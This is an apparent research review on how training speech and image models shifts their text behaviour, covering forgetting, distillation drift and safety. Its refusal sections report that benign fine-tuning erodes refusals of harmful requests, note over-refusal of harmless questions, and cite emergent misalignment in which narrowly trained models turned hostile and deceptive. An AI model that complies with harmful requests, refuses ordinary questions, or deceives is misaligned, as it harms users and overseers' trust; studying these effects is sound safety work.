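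A wider range of topics doesn't seem to help by itself. Cuervo and colleagues trained one set of models on audiobooks and conversational recordings, and another on synthesised readings of educational web pages, which cover far more subjects. With ordinary next-token training, the models drifted slightly more on the broader material. They drifted less when the training target included the original text model's predictions. Two models trained entirely on such predictions scored 0.5 and 0.9 points higher than their backbones on typed questions, even though training had changed the whole backbone.

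The number of training steps matters, but much of the damage can come early. When Xiang and colleagues fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, its average score on typed questions fell from 77.3 to 61.2 in the first 2,000 steps, and then only to 59.2 by step 10,000. With LoRA it fell more slowly, to 75.1 at step 2,000 and 70.0 at step 10,000. VoiceTextBlender's two-stage version scored 0.262 on BBH after 15,000 steps of LoRA, compared with 0.002 for the version that trained LoRA from the start. But its GSM8K score still fell to 0.068 and its MMLU score almost to the level of guessing, so stopping early would have saved only some abilities.

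Learning rate is a plausible factor, but none of these studies isolated it. Xiang and colleagues, whose LoRA models lost little text ability, used a peak rate of 0.00002. Peng and colleagues used a rate five times as high, while Dutt, Hanspal and colleagues used one ten times as high. Both groups saw severe losses. This agrees with the earlier finding that LoRA causes more forgetting at high learning rates, but the three studies also differ in their data, rank and length of training.

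Larger models do not reliably lose less text ability. Under full fine-tuning, the two larger models in Xiang and colleagues' study lost 18.1 and 18.8 points, while the two smaller ones lost 6.8 and 12.8. The larger models started from higher scores and so had more to lose. With LoRA, model family mattered more than size. Both Qwen models lost about 7 points, while both Llama models stayed within about one point of their original scores. Ratzlaff and colleagues suggest that stronger text models lose more, because Mistral started out better than Vicuna and lost more. Two backbones are weak evidence for a general rule, but the comparison shows that a training recipe that harms one backbone can leave another unharmed.

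The best-supported factor in how much text ability is lost is how freely the backbone can change. With the same data and learning rate, Xiang and colleagues found that full fine-tuning lost four times as much text ability as LoRA for the same speech score. Most other comparisons changed several things at once.

### When training on text leaves speech behind

Developers also continue to train speech models on text, for example to teach them new facts. Hsu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Repairing Speech Access After Text Updates with Frozen Affine Fields*, tested whether a model can recall such facts when asked aloud. They fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which accepts both text and speech, on 14,267 typed questions with their answers. Afterwards the model answered 91.9% of the questions exactly right when they were typed, but only 15.2% when they were spoken. For example, it correctly named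 Topeka as the capital of Kansas when asked in writing, but answered Manhattan when asked aloud.

The model had the facts in its weights but often failed to retrieve them when questions were spoken, and not simply because it failed to recognise the questions. For each of 600 spoken questions, Hsu and colleagues searched for the typed question with the most similar internal vector. It was the same question 50.3% of the time, compared with 0.17% by chance. On a smaller set of 201 questions, the model answered 21.9% correctly from speech, but 69.2% when a speech recogniser first turned the recording into text.

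Part of the gap may come from the prompt format, since typed questions used a plain question-and-answer layout and spoken ones used the model's usual audio format. The comparison is also between typed and spoken questions after the update, so it shows that new facts didn't carry over to speech, not that speech got worse.

This seems to conflict with the evidence that training on speech can greatly change a model's answers to text. One possible explanation is that a general habit, such as answering briefly, can spread between channels that overlap only modestly, while recalling a particular fact may require the spoken question to produce almost the same internal vector as the typed one.

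Later training can also make speech recognition worse. *From Failure Taxonomy to Intervention* (2026) describes a model that moderates video and live streams using both sound and pictures. A final stage of instruction training improved its reasoning about audio, but its error on FLEURS, a multilingual transcription test, rose from 18.0% to 33.9%. That stage used a mixture of input types, so the damage didn't come from training on text alone. But a developer who checked only the reasoning scores would likewise have seen progress and missed the rise in transcription errors.

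### Tests that catch drift

When Xiang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA, its average score on typed questions fell only from 72.4 to 71.4. Within that average, its instruction-following score fell from 71.1 to 59.2, while its score on OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, rose from 72.1 to 81.1. Some of the rise may reflect transcription errors in the baseline, but either way the average hides the drop in instruction following.

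Comparing answers one by one reveals more. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 typed questions correctly, both before and after training on speech:

| Kind of question | Number | Right before | Right after | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 50 | 30 | 39 | 1 | 10 |
| Arithmetic | 30 | 16 | 13 | 5 | 2 |
| Format instructions | 20 | 14 | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| Total | 100 | 60 | 60 | 13 | 13 |

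Accuracy is unchanged, but 26 answers have flipped between right and wrong, and success on format instructions has dropped from 70% to 40%. Counting flips takes almost no extra work, because a developer who has measured accuracy for both models already has the answers. If the models choose their words at random, some answers will change between two runs of the same model, so the developer also has to measure how often that happens.

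The choice of questions affects how many flips appear. Dutta and colleagues found that compressing models by storing their weights at 4 bits flipped 8 to 16% of answers on MMLU but only 3 to 6% on PIQA, an easier test. On GSM8K, where the model has to reason through several steps, 8-bit and 4-bit compression flipped 12 to 30% of answers. Tests with hard questions and long answers are therefore more sensitive. The MMLU figures would have been 43% higher if Dutta and colleagues had also counted changes from one wrong answer to another.

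KL divergence doesn't need right answers at all. Cuervo and colleagues define forgetting as

F = Σ KL(Q(next token | text) ‖ P(next token | text))

where Q is the original text model and P is the model after speech training. Both models read the same typed passage, and the sum adds up how far apart their predictions are at each position. A developer can compute F on any text and follow it during training. Among the models that Cuervo and colleagues trained on narrow speech data, F accounted for about 74% of the variation in average text accuracy. But that accuracy moved little, even when ordinary training on speech clearly raised F. The divergence registered a change that the benchmarks mostly missed.

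The number of changed tokens falls more slowly than the KL divergence. For a small change to the weights, KL divergence grows with the square of the change, while the shift in the scores of competing tokens grows in proportion to it. Consistent with this, Felicio found that in compressed models, the share of positions where the preferred token changes rises with roughly the square root of the KL divergence. Cutting the divergence to a quarter would therefore only about halve the number of changed tokens.

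Cuervo and colleagues computed F on educational web pages, which contain few of the instructions people type to an assistant. A low F is therefore weak evidence about how the model follows instructions or what it refuses.

Format checks test that behaviour directly. Lu, Kuan and Lee give a model a recording with a typed task, then add a requirement that has nothing to do with the sound, such as answering in capital letters or in JSON, a standard data format. A program checks most of the answers, and another model judges whether the speech model reasons step by step when asked to. As a reference, they give the original text model a written description of the recording. The last column is the change relative to the original score:

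| Speech model | Original text model (%) | After speech training (%) | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTU-AS | 64.7 | 29.2 | −54.9% |
| SALMONN | 74.1 | 36.9 | −50.2% |
| BLSP-emo | 73.3 | 60.2 | −17.9% |
| DiVA | 92.5 | 76.1 | −17.7% |
| DeSTA2 | 92.5 | 89.2 | −3.6% |

The two models with the largest losses were both trained with LoRA to limit forgetting. The other three were trained on answers generated by their original text models. This may have helped, although two of them still lost almost a fifth of their score.

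SALMONN's word error rate on ordinary speech transcription was 2.64%, close to the 2.49% of a dedicated speech recogniser. When Lu, Kuan and Lee asked it to transcribe the same speech and also follow a format rule, the error rate rose to 18.48%. They reduced the strength of its LoRA update to an eighth, without retraining, and the format score rose from 36.9% to 68.1%. This is good evidence that the update had caused most of the loss. Every prompt in the test includes a recording, so the sound itself may account for some of the remaining difference. Running the same format checks on text-only prompts would measure text drift alone.

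## What happens to refusals

Tests of knowledge and mathematics contain no requests that a model should refuse, so a model can keep its scores on them after fine-tuning and still refuse harmful requests less often. A developer will notice this only by testing the model on harmful requests before and after training.

### Why refusals can change when abilities don't

Developers usually teach refusal late in training. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as fine-tuning on harmful requests paired with refusals. The model learns to refuse when it meets certain cues. Some of those cues are harmless, so it also refuses innocent questions, such as how to kill a computer process. Speech models mostly inherit their refusals from this kind of training on text.

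In a training set of harmless spoken questions, every question is answered. The model is never rewarded for refusing, and the loss doesn't rise if it stops refusing. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) warns that even harmless fine-tuning can disturb the weights that safe behaviour depends on.

That can't be the whole explanation, because the same data may not test arithmetic either. Refusal may be more fragile because it depends so much on the first word. *Reshaping Representation Space to Balance the Safety and Over-rejection* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2025) observes that refusals typically begin with "I", as in "I'm sorry", and answers with a word like "The" or "Sure". Suppose a model gives "I" a probability of 0.6 and "Sure" 0.4. If training on answers raises the logit for "Sure" by 1, the probability of "I" drops to 0.36 and the model will probably comply. If an arithmetic answer's logit leads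 its rival's by 4, the same shift only lowers the answer's probability from 0.98 to 0.95.

Yang, Qu and colleagues also trained speech models on only the first token of the reply, which was "I" for harmful spoken questions and an ordinary opening for harmless ones. In Qwen2-Audio, this cut the share of harmful replies to typed requests from 10.9% to 1.4%, but it raised refusals of harmless questions from 1.3% to 10.1%. Evidently, a very small change to the training target can greatly change how often a model refuses.

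### Harmless training on speech

Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, cite earlier work in which harmless fine-tuning made text models more willing to answer unsafe prompts. Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026), in *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, looked for the same effect in the speech models Audio Flamingo 3, Kimi-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni.

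They froze the audio encoders and trained LoRA in the backbones, using random samples from 6,083 spoken questions about subjects such as geography and history. They then played each model two sets of harmful requests, 520 from AdvBench and 939 from SafetyBench, which they had converted to speech with a synthesiser. A classifier judged whether each reply was harmful. The table gives the percentage of harmful replies before training and after training on a quarter, half or three-quarters of the questions:

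| Model | Harmful requests | Before | 25% of data | 50% of data | 75% of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | AdvBench | 4.62 | 5.38 | 2.88 | 32.69 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | AdvBench | 7.69 | 13.85 | 18.27 | 24.62 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | AdvBench | 0.19 | 5.19 | 12.31 | 10.96 |
| Kimi-Audio | SafetyBench | 14.16 | 12.78 | 12.46 | 25.45 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | SafetyBench | 11.71 | 19.60 | 21.83 | 24.71 |
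| Qwen2.5-Omni | SafetyBench | 3.41 | 19.28 | 22.36 | 21.94 |

Compliance rose in 15 of the 18 cases. All three falls were in Kimi-Audio, whose AdvBench figure dropped to 2.88% with half the data and then jumped to 32.69% with three-quarters. The figures have no error bars, and a swing that large suggests the choice of sample, or chance, matters a good deal. Readers also can't use the table to rank the models, because the training settings differed. Kimi-Audio's learning rate, for instance, was ten times that of Audio Flamingo 3.

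Some harmless data weakened refusals considerably more than a random sample did. Roh and colleagues tested whether the general ability of models trained on such data had collapsed too. The worst-affected Kimi-Audio model they tested gave harmful replies to 65.6% of AdvBench requests, and its score on spoken reasoning questions fell from 63.7 to 58.4. Qwen2.5-Omni's compliance reached 30.1%, but its reasoning score rose from 59.5 to 60.2. The loss of refusals was therefore mostly separate from any loss of ability, though Kimi-Audio lost 16.4 points on one of the four reasoning tasks.

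The kind of answer in the training data also seems to matter. When Roh and colleagues trained two of the models on examples that included written-out reasoning, AdvBench compliance rose by less than one percentage point. In some replies, the model began to comply, then wrote in its reasoning that the request was harmful and stopped complying.

### The same questions as text and as sound

Roh and colleagues also trained two of the models on transcripts of the spoken questions, keeping the LoRA settings and the number of steps the same. This comparison used a selected quarter of the data, not a random one, so its figures don't match those in the table. The test was again AdvBench, read aloud:

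| Model | Before training | After training on transcripts | After training on audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.69% | 2.12% | 20.19% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.19% | 16.35% | 9.42% |

Fine-tuning Audio Flamingo 3 on the same content made it safer when the content was text and less safe when it was audio. Both formats made Qwen2.5-Omni less safe, and text had the larger effect.

Roh and colleagues attribute the difference to the connectors. Audio Flamingo 3's connector compresses the encoder's output, which they think places speech far from the text inputs on which the model learned to refuse. They describe Qwen2.5-Omni's connector as passing the encoder's output on almost unchanged, so speech and text overlap more and training on either disturbs the same refusals. This fits the overlap account, but two models are too few to establish it, and these two differ in more than their connectors.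 If the explanation is right, training on speech should weaken refusal of typed requests more in Qwen2.5-Omni than in Audio Flamingo 3. The experiment didn't test this, because every harmful request in it was spoken.

### Tracing refusal inside the model

To see where refusals were failing, Roh and colleagues measured a "refusal direction" in each layer of the backbone. They gave the original model the 520 AdvBench requests and recorded its internal vector at the last input token. Then they averaged the vectors for the requests it refused, averaged those for the requests it answered, and subtracted the second average from the first:

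r = mean(refused) − mean(complied)

They scaled r to length 1 and took its dot product with the fine-tuned model's vectors. For example, if the refused requests average (4, 1) and the others (1, 1), r is (3, 0), which scales to (1, 0). A fine-tuned model whose vector is (0.5, 2) then has a refusal signal of 0.5, compared with 4 before fine-tuning.

In the original models, this signal rose sharply between layers 20 and 26, near the end of the network. Training Audio Flamingo 3 on a quarter of the audio data cut the signal at layer 26 from about 186 to 34, and training it on three-quarters cut the signal to 8. Training on a quarter of the transcripts left it close to its original level. These results match the pattern of refusals in that model well.

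The Qwen2.5-Omni measurement is much weaker. The original model complied with only one of 520 requests, so the "complied" average was a single vector, and the direction includes whatever was peculiar to that request, such as its topic or length. The signal also matches the model's behaviour less closely. With a quarter of the data, it was about 42 after training on text and about 37 after training on audio, although the text-trained model complied more often. Even for Audio Flamingo 3, where the original model complied with 40 requests, the direction may partly reflect the topics of those requests.

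Roh and colleagues conclude that the trained models still recognise harmful content but no longer act on that recognition. The frozen encoder is only partial evidence, because the backbone also interprets requests, and training changed the backbone. Their test of a safety instruction is stronger evidence.

### Two remedies

That instruction was a system prompt, which is text that the developer places before the user's request. It told the model to refuse anything illegal, harmful or dangerous. Roh and colleagues added it to three badly affected models without retraining them. AdvBench compliance fell from 65.6% to zero in Kimi-Audio, from 24.4% to zero in Audio Flamingo 3 and from 30.1% to 0.6% in Qwen2.5-Omni. With this prompt, the models could evidently still identify which requests to refuse.

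With the prompt in place, Qwen2.5-Omni still gave harmful replies to 5.9% of SafetyBench requests, more than the 3.4% before any fine-tuning. Roh and colleagues don't report how many harmless requests the models refused with the prompt, and a model that refuses everything would also score zero for harmful replies.

The other remedy was to train only on examples far from harmful content, by either of two measures of distance. It worked in Audio Flamingo 3, where compliance ended below its original level in all 12 tests. Results were mixed in Kimi-Audio, where compliance rose to 21.5% on AdvBench. The remedy failed in Qwen2.5-Omni: compliance ended above its original level in 11 of 12 tests and was as high as 21.3% on SafetyBench. Roh and colleagues suggest that a model that initially gives almost no harmful replies is sensitive to any fine-tuning.

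### Typed requests after training on speech

Granite-speech's developers claim to preserve text safety by switching the speech adapter off for typed input. An ordinary adapter stays on for typed input, so its effect on text safety has to be measured.

The nearest thing to a direct measurement is another experiment by Yang, Qu and colleagues. They trained LoRA on 1,400 spoken questions with safe answers, kept the audio encoders frozen, and tested the models on harmful requests before and after. The aim was to make the models safer. The table gives the percentage of harmful replies:

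| Model | Typed, before | Typed, after | Spoken, before | Spoken, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Audio | 19.5 | 36.3 | 56.7 | 24.9 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 10.9 | 36.1 | 28.1 | 19.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 13.1 | 24.0 | 10.0 | 34.0 |

The spoken requests came with a short written instruction to answer the recording. Judged only on these requests, the two older models had become safer, but they had become much worse at refusing typed requests.

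Some of the training questions were harmful ones with safe answers, so this isn't quite a test of harmless training. The typed test was also unusual because, for at least the two older models, the prompt presented the typed request as the content of a recording and asked for detailed steps. Still, the result is good evidence that training on speech can weaken refusals in text. Such training can also strengthen them, as the first-token training did in all three models.

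An earlier paper by the same group, *Audio Is the Achilles' Heel* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2024), tested models on typed requests with no audio. Qwen-Audio gave harmful replies in 7.5% of attempts and Qwen2-Audio in 6.6%, against 2.2% for Qwen-7B-Chat, which the paper treats as their backbone. But Lu, Kuan and Lee report that both speech models were built from Qwen-7B before it had learned to follow instructions, not from the chat model. Some of the gap may therefore come from the chat model's separate training.

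In the same paper, SALMONN-7B gave fewer harmful replies than its backbone (24.0% against 40.0%) because it often produced irrelevant text, which the automatic judge didn't count as harmful. A fall in harmful replies can therefore mean that a model has become less coherent.

The gap between refusal rates in speech and text may be smaller in newer models. *VoxSafeBench* (2026) found that leading speech models refuse harmful requests about as often in speech as in text. The comparison covers only models already trained on speech, so it doesn't show whether that training changed both rates.

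### Typed requests after training on images

In *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) gave the same text-only requests to models that accept images and to their backbones, the language models they were built from. Vicuna-7B failed to refuse 3.3% of AdvBench requests. LLaVA, which was built from it, failed to refuse 6.5% after full fine-tuning and 10.6% after LoRA fine-tuning. MiniGPT-v2 failed to refuse 19.0%, compared with 0% for its backbone, Llama-2.

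LoRA's worse result suggests that a method that preserves a model's abilities may not preserve its refusals. Zong and colleagues suspected that LoRA had learned more readily from a small number of harmful examples in the training data. After they removed the ones they could identify and retrained, the two methods had similar rates, 5.8% and 6.0%, both still higher than the backbone's. LLaVA's training mixture also includes text conversations, so images may not have caused all of the change.

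*How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest evidence that fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals without reducing its ability. Llama-2-Chat was trained on LLaVA's training data after unsafe text and pictures had been filtered out. Harmful replies to typed requests rose from 10.4% to 54.4%, while the average of seven text ability tests stayed at 51.4. Most of that rise came from WildJailbreak, a set with many requests designed to get past refusals. On SorryBench, the other set, harmful replies rose from 6.5% to 26.2%.

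Llama-2-Chat refused 68% of safe questions before training and 19.6% afterwards, so part of the change was an improvement. Training had made the model more willing to answer in general, as one would expect from training that rewarded only answers.

Lee and colleagues then froze layers 6 to 14, which earlier work had linked to refusal. The model gave harmful replies to 41.3% of typed requests, compared with 58.6% when they trained every layer. Freezing the layers below or above that range didn't help. The middle layers clearly matter, but freezing them prevented less than half of the damage.

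*Learning To See But Forgetting To Follow* (Pantazopoulos, Parekh and colleagues, 2024) also reports more harmful replies from three image models than from the language models they were built on. The image models always received a picture, even if only a blank one, so the results mix the effect of training with the effect of the image.

### When narrow training spreads

Besides making models more willing to help with harmful requests, as in the studies above, fine-tuning can make them produce harmful content that nobody asked for. In *Nature* in January 2026, Betley and colleagues reported that models trained only to write insecure code also expressed hostility to humans, gave malicious advice and acted deceptively on unrelated subjects. They call this emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) defines it as an increase in misaligned behaviour outside the subject of the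 training data, excluding changes that only reflect lost ability.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced it but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the data. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that it was strongest on prompts whose internal vectors were close to those of the training data, roughly as the overlap account would predict. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73.

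The effect of fine-tuning on images can carry over to text-only prompts. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) used LoRA to train Gemma3-4B on pictures of faces paired with racist answers, then asked it about unrelated subjects. Another model scored the worst of three replies from 0 (harmless) to 100. At LoRA rank 128, the average score was 41.2 for typed prompts and 70.7 for prompts with pictures. At rank 8, it was 1.2 for typed prompts, close to the original model's level, and 39.1 for prompts with pictures.

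This training data was openly harmful, so the scores don't predict the effects of ordinary speech or image training. They show that a low rank can sometimes keep most of a change from spreading to text inputs, at least in one short training run.

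## Why matching speech answers to text answers can change the text answers

Distillation trains a speech model to answer a recording the way a text model answers its transcript. Using a text model as the target does not guarantee that the speech model's text behaviour is preserved, because the loss only measures whether the two sets of answers match. It can reach its minimum while the model's answers to typed questions change.

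### The losses in BLSP-KD

The warning about this comes from Wang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *BLSP-KD*. They began with recordings and transcripts, and had a text model, Qwen-7B-chat, write a continuation of each transcript. Each training example therefore has a recording s, a transcript x and a continuation y. At every position j in the continuation, the response loss compares the text model's prediction after the transcript with the speech model's prediction after the recording:

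response loss = −Σ p(v | x, y<j) log p_θ(v | s, y<j)

The sum covers every position j and every token v in the vocabulary. Both models receive the same earlier tokens of the continuation, y<j, and θ stands for the weights being trained.

A second loss makes the same comparison within the question itself. After the spoken words "How many legs does a", the speech model should predict the next word as the text model would after the typed ones:

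input loss = −Σ p(v | x<i) log p_θ(v | s<i)

This requires one speech vector per text token, which an ordinary connector doesn't produce. Wang, Liao and colleagues use a connector that gives each vector a weight, adds up the weights in order, and ends a token whenever the total reaches 1. If the weights are 0.4, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8, the first token takes the first two vectors and 0.3 of the third vector's weight, and the second token takes the remaining 0.2 and the fourth vector. The input loss needs only recordings and transcripts, with no example answers.

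In most of their experiments the backbone stays frozen, so the answers to text cannot change. They warn that if the backbone is also trained, ordinary LoRA would change its behaviour on every kind of input, leading to a "degenerate solution" that minimises the loss but also alters the answers to text. They don't test this, because their only experiment that adapts the backbone uses partial LoRA, which acts only on speech tokens.

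The paper doesn't say whether the teacher's weights would change under ordinary LoRA. They don't change in its own experiments, because typed text always goes through the original weights. With an ordinary adapter, the teacher could be either frozen or live. A frozen teacher keeps the original weights throughout. A live teacher is the model being trained, given the transcript instead of the recording, so each update to the student also changes the teacher. The warning holds in both cases, but for different reasons.

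### A worked example

Suppose the model must answer "yes" or "no", and let the logit be the lead of "yes" over "no". Training changes a single number, g, which starts at zero and affects both channels:

speech logit = g

text logit = 2 + 0.6g

Before training, the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.88 when the question is typed and 0.50 when it is spoken. The overlap is 0.6, as in the earlier example, so training moves the text answer 0.6 times as far as the speech answer.

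With a frozen teacher, the target for speech is the original text logit, 2. Training stops at g = 2, where the speech answer matches the target and the loss is zero. But the text logit has risen to 3.2, which raises the probability of "yes" for the typed question from 0.88 to 0.96.

With a live teacher, the loss is zero when the two current logits are equal. This happens when g = 2 + 0.6g, so g = 5 and both answers have a probability of 0.993.

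Developers often stop gradients on the teacher's side, which holds the teacher's answer constant within each training step, but this doesn't prevent the drift. If the student fully matches each target before the developer recomputes it, the target goes from 2 to 3.2, then to 3.92, and so on towards the same 5.

The table adds the case in which the update reaches speech alone. The last two columns give KL divergences:

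| Training | g | "Yes" to speech | "Yes" to text | Original text answer to new text answer | New text answer to new speech answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0 | 0.328 |
| Frozen teacher | 2 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.056 | 0.040 |
| Live teacher | 5 | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.237 | 0 |
| Either teacher, update on speech only | 2 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0 | 0 |

The change in g that makes the model more confident in a correct "yes" also affects typed questions that have no spoken version in the training data. For example, if one of these questions has a text logit of −0.5 + 0.6g, the original model prefers "no" and gives "yes" a probability of 0.38. The frozen teacher's solution raises that probability to 0.67 and the live teacher's raises it to 0.92, so both switch the preferred answer to "yes".

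Whether a live teacher causes more drift than a frozen one depends on the overlap k. A frozen teacher moves the text logit by 2k, and a live teacher moves it by 2k/(1 − k). At k = 0.1 the shifts are almost the same, 0.20 and 0.22. At k = −0.5 the live teacher moves the text logit less (−0.67 rather than −1), because the text and speech logits move toward each other. At k = 1 with a live teacher, the text logit rises as fast as the speech logit, so the gap between them never closes.

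A real model also has a connector, which affects only speech. Let the speech logit be c + g, where c is the connector's contribution. With a frozen teacher, any c and g that add up to 2 give zero loss. The solution c = 2 and g = 0 causes no drift, but its loss is no lower than that of the others. Plain gradient descent at equal learning rates changes c and g equally, so both end at 1 and the text probability rises from 0.881 to 0.93. If the connector learns 20 times as fast, g ends near 0.1 and the text probability rises only to 0.887. Cuervo and colleagues set the connector's learning rate at 20 times the backbone's, which may help to explain why their models drifted so little.

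### What each teacher leaves unconstrained

With a frozen teacher, training pulls the model's answers to speech towards the original model's answers to text, but does not constrain the new model's own answers to text. With a live teacher, the loss compares the model's current answers to speech and text, so both can change as long as they match. For example, a model that gave "yes" a probability of 0.5 for every question, spoken or written, would have zero loss with a live teacher. The loss with a frozen teacher would penalise that model on every question to which the original model had a clear answer.

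Cuervo and colleagues measure the two faults separately. Their forgetting score F, described earlier, compares the original model's answers to text with the adapted model's answers to text. Their misalignment score compares the adapted model's own answers in the two channels:

M = Σ KL(P(next token | text) ‖ P(next token | speech))

M compares the answers that the adapted model, P, gives to speech with those it gives to text, so M has the same form as a live teacher's loss. A model can therefore score perfectly on M however far its text answers have drifted from the original model's.

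We can also use the two scores to see when a frozen teacher protects text answers. With a frozen teacher, zero loss means that the new speech answers equal the original text answers, so the new text answers can differ from the original ones only if the model still answers speech and text differently. In the worked example, the scores still differ, at 0.88 for speech and 0.96 for text. As a connector makes speech look more like text inside the backbone, the frozen teacher's loss should also indirectly constrain answers to typed questions. Wang, Li and colleagues constrain these answers directly by adding a second distillation term with typed questions as input.

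### Cross-entropy under the name of KL

Wang, Liao and colleagues call both of their losses KL losses, but their formulas are cross-entropies. Cross-entropy is the KL divergence plus the teacher's entropy, a measure of its uncertainty. When the teacher is frozen, its entropy is constant, so minimizing cross-entropy trains the model in the same way as minimizing KL divergence.

With a live teacher and stopped gradients, each training step is the same under either loss, but the reported loss can be misleading. In the worked example, cross-entropy starts at 0.693. With a frozen teacher, it can't fall below 0.365, the entropy of the original text answer. With a live teacher, it falls to 0.040 because the teacher comes to put almost all its probability on one answer. A developer comparing the two training curves would prefer the live-teacher run, even though it moved the text answer further.

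If gradients also flow through the live teacher, minimising cross-entropy gives a different solution from minimising KL divergence. At g = 5 the two answers agree and the KL divergence is zero, but the cross-entropy can still fall if the teacher's entropy does. At g = 10 the text probability is 0.9997 and the cross-entropy has dropped from 0.040 to 0.003, even though the two answers agree slightly less well. The cross-entropy has no minimum at any finite g, so it keeps rewarding greater certainty, whether or not that certainty is justified. Using true KL divergence removes this incentive, but the optimiser can still improve agreement by moving the text answer towards the speech answer.

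### Collapse in self-supervised learning

Researchers who train image models without labels have long dealt with an extreme version of the live teacher's problem, called collapse. In methods such as BYOL, SimSiam and DINO, a network processes two altered copies of one picture, a pair similar to a recording and its transcript, and learns to give them matching outputs. The network collapses if it gives the same output for every picture, because the outputs then match perfectly even though it has learned nothing.

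*Panda* (2025), which applies the approach to particle-physics data, describes two forms of collapse. The model either spreads its probability evenly over all outputs (uniform collapse) or puts all of it on one output, whatever the input. The KL divergence is zero in both cases. With gradients stopped on the teacher's side, the training signal vanishes too, so the model stays collapsed.

The usual ways to prevent collapse treat the two sides differently. BYOL gives the student an extra module, the predictor, which is trained to predict the teacher's output (*Self-Supervised Learning for Speaker Recognition*, 2026). SimSiam also has a predictor and uses the same weights on both sides, but stops gradients on one of them. DINO sharpens the teacher's probabilities to discourage uniform collapse, and subtracts a running average from the teacher's outputs so that no single output dominates. DINO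 and *Panda* also build the teacher from a slow moving average of the student's weights. In *Panda*, each step initially keeps 99.4% of the teacher's old weights and takes 0.6% from the student's, and the student's share shrinks to zero by the end of training.

These methods of preventing collapse are designed to keep a model's outputs varied and informative. They don't preserve its earlier behaviour, because they were designed for image models trained from scratch, which have none. In the worked example, a moving-average teacher that keeps following the student still ends at g = 5, but more slowly. A speech model could therefore avoid collapse entirely while its text answers still drift a great deal.

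### Language models that teach themselves

Since 2025, developers of text models have often used one model as both teacher and student, giving the teacher an advantage such as extra information. Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled RLVR*, analyse what happens when the two share weights. They split the change in the loss after each step into the student's progress towards the current target and the drift of the target. Gradient descent makes the first part negative, but the second can be positive or negative. In the worked example, when g goes from 0 to 2, the student's progress lowers the KL divergence by 0.328 and the target's drift raises it by 0.040.

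They also list as a drawback of frozen teachers that the student can never become better than the model it started from. That limit is an advantage for a developer who wants typed answers to stay the same.

Guo, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *When Should the Teacher Move?*, tested how often the teacher should change. They trained Qwen3-8B on chemistry questions, with a teacher that was an earlier copy of the student and also received feedback on the student's attempts. Gradients never flowed through the teacher. The runs differed in how often the teacher copied the student's weights:

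| Teacher takes on the student's weights | Mean KL divergence | Test score after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Every step | – | Run stopped early |
| Every 2 steps | 0.031 | 0.225 |
| Every 3 steps | 0.085 | 0.673 |
| Every 50 steps | 0.005 | 0.755 |
| Moving average, 4% per step | 0.022 | 0.713 |
| Never | 0.008 | 0.697 |

With a copy at every step, the model's outputs grew past 8,000 tokens by step 10, and Guo and colleagues soon had to end the run. With a copy every two steps, answers suddenly lengthened around step 87. That run had a lower KL divergence than the run with a copy every three steps, but its test score was only a third as high, so close agreement between teacher and student did not guarantee that the model still worked.

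Copying the student into the teacher every 50 steps gave the best results over 100 steps, but in a longer run the model collapsed at step 189 and its final score was zero. Guo and colleagues attribute the collapse to the teacher copying the student while it was drifting, then training it to reproduce the fault. They got their best long run, with a score of 0.806, by allowing a copy only after the student's results had improved and its answer lengths were stable.

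These failures may not carry over fully to speech. In both studies the teacher has information that the student lacks, and Yang, Qin and colleagues attribute much of the instability to this difference. Some of their trained models referred to a "reference solution" they had not been given. A clear recording contains nearly everything in its transcript, so a student that hears the recording can come much closer to matching a teacher that reads the transcript.

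A live teacher can also work better than a frozen one. *Recurrent Self-Improvement* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) used models that pass each token through the same layers four times. The prediction after two passes was trained to match the prediction after four, which served as the teacher. The paper's formula for how the teacher changes after one training step matches the earlier account of drift, with the teacher in the place of text. On three sets of competition mathematics problems, the larger model averaged 55.5 before training, 59.4 with a frozen teacher and 62.4 with a live one.

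So the teacher's drift was an improvement here. But Wang, Qian and colleagues wanted better answers, so for them a change from wrong to right was a success. Someone trying to preserve text behaviour has to count it as drift.

### What speech developers do now

Many recent speech projects use a frozen teacher. In *Distilling Text LMs into Speech-to-Speech LMs by Matching Internal Text Predictions*, Chou, Zhou and Livescu train a model that listens to the start of a recording and then continues it, predicting each word as text before producing its sound. The frozen teacher is the original Qwen3 backbone, and the loss for the predicted words mixes two terms:

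(1 − λ) × ordinary next-token loss + λ × KL(teacher‖student)

A separate loss trains the sound. One batch in five, on average, contains only text and uses the ordinary next-token loss.

Chou, Zhou and Livescu compared versions of the model trained with and without text-only batches and distillation. Text-only batches alone reduced how much factual knowledge the model lost, and distillation reduced it further. Distillation also raised scores on a typed story-completion test, although the distillation loss applied only to predictions that followed speech. They conclude that distillation limits how much speech training changes the backbone. One would expect a frozen teacher to give this indirect protection, but the model was still far from matching its teacher. On a test of factual completions, the original backbone produced the right answer within five tries for 77.9% of typed prompts, while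 the distilled model did so for 22.4% of spoken ones.

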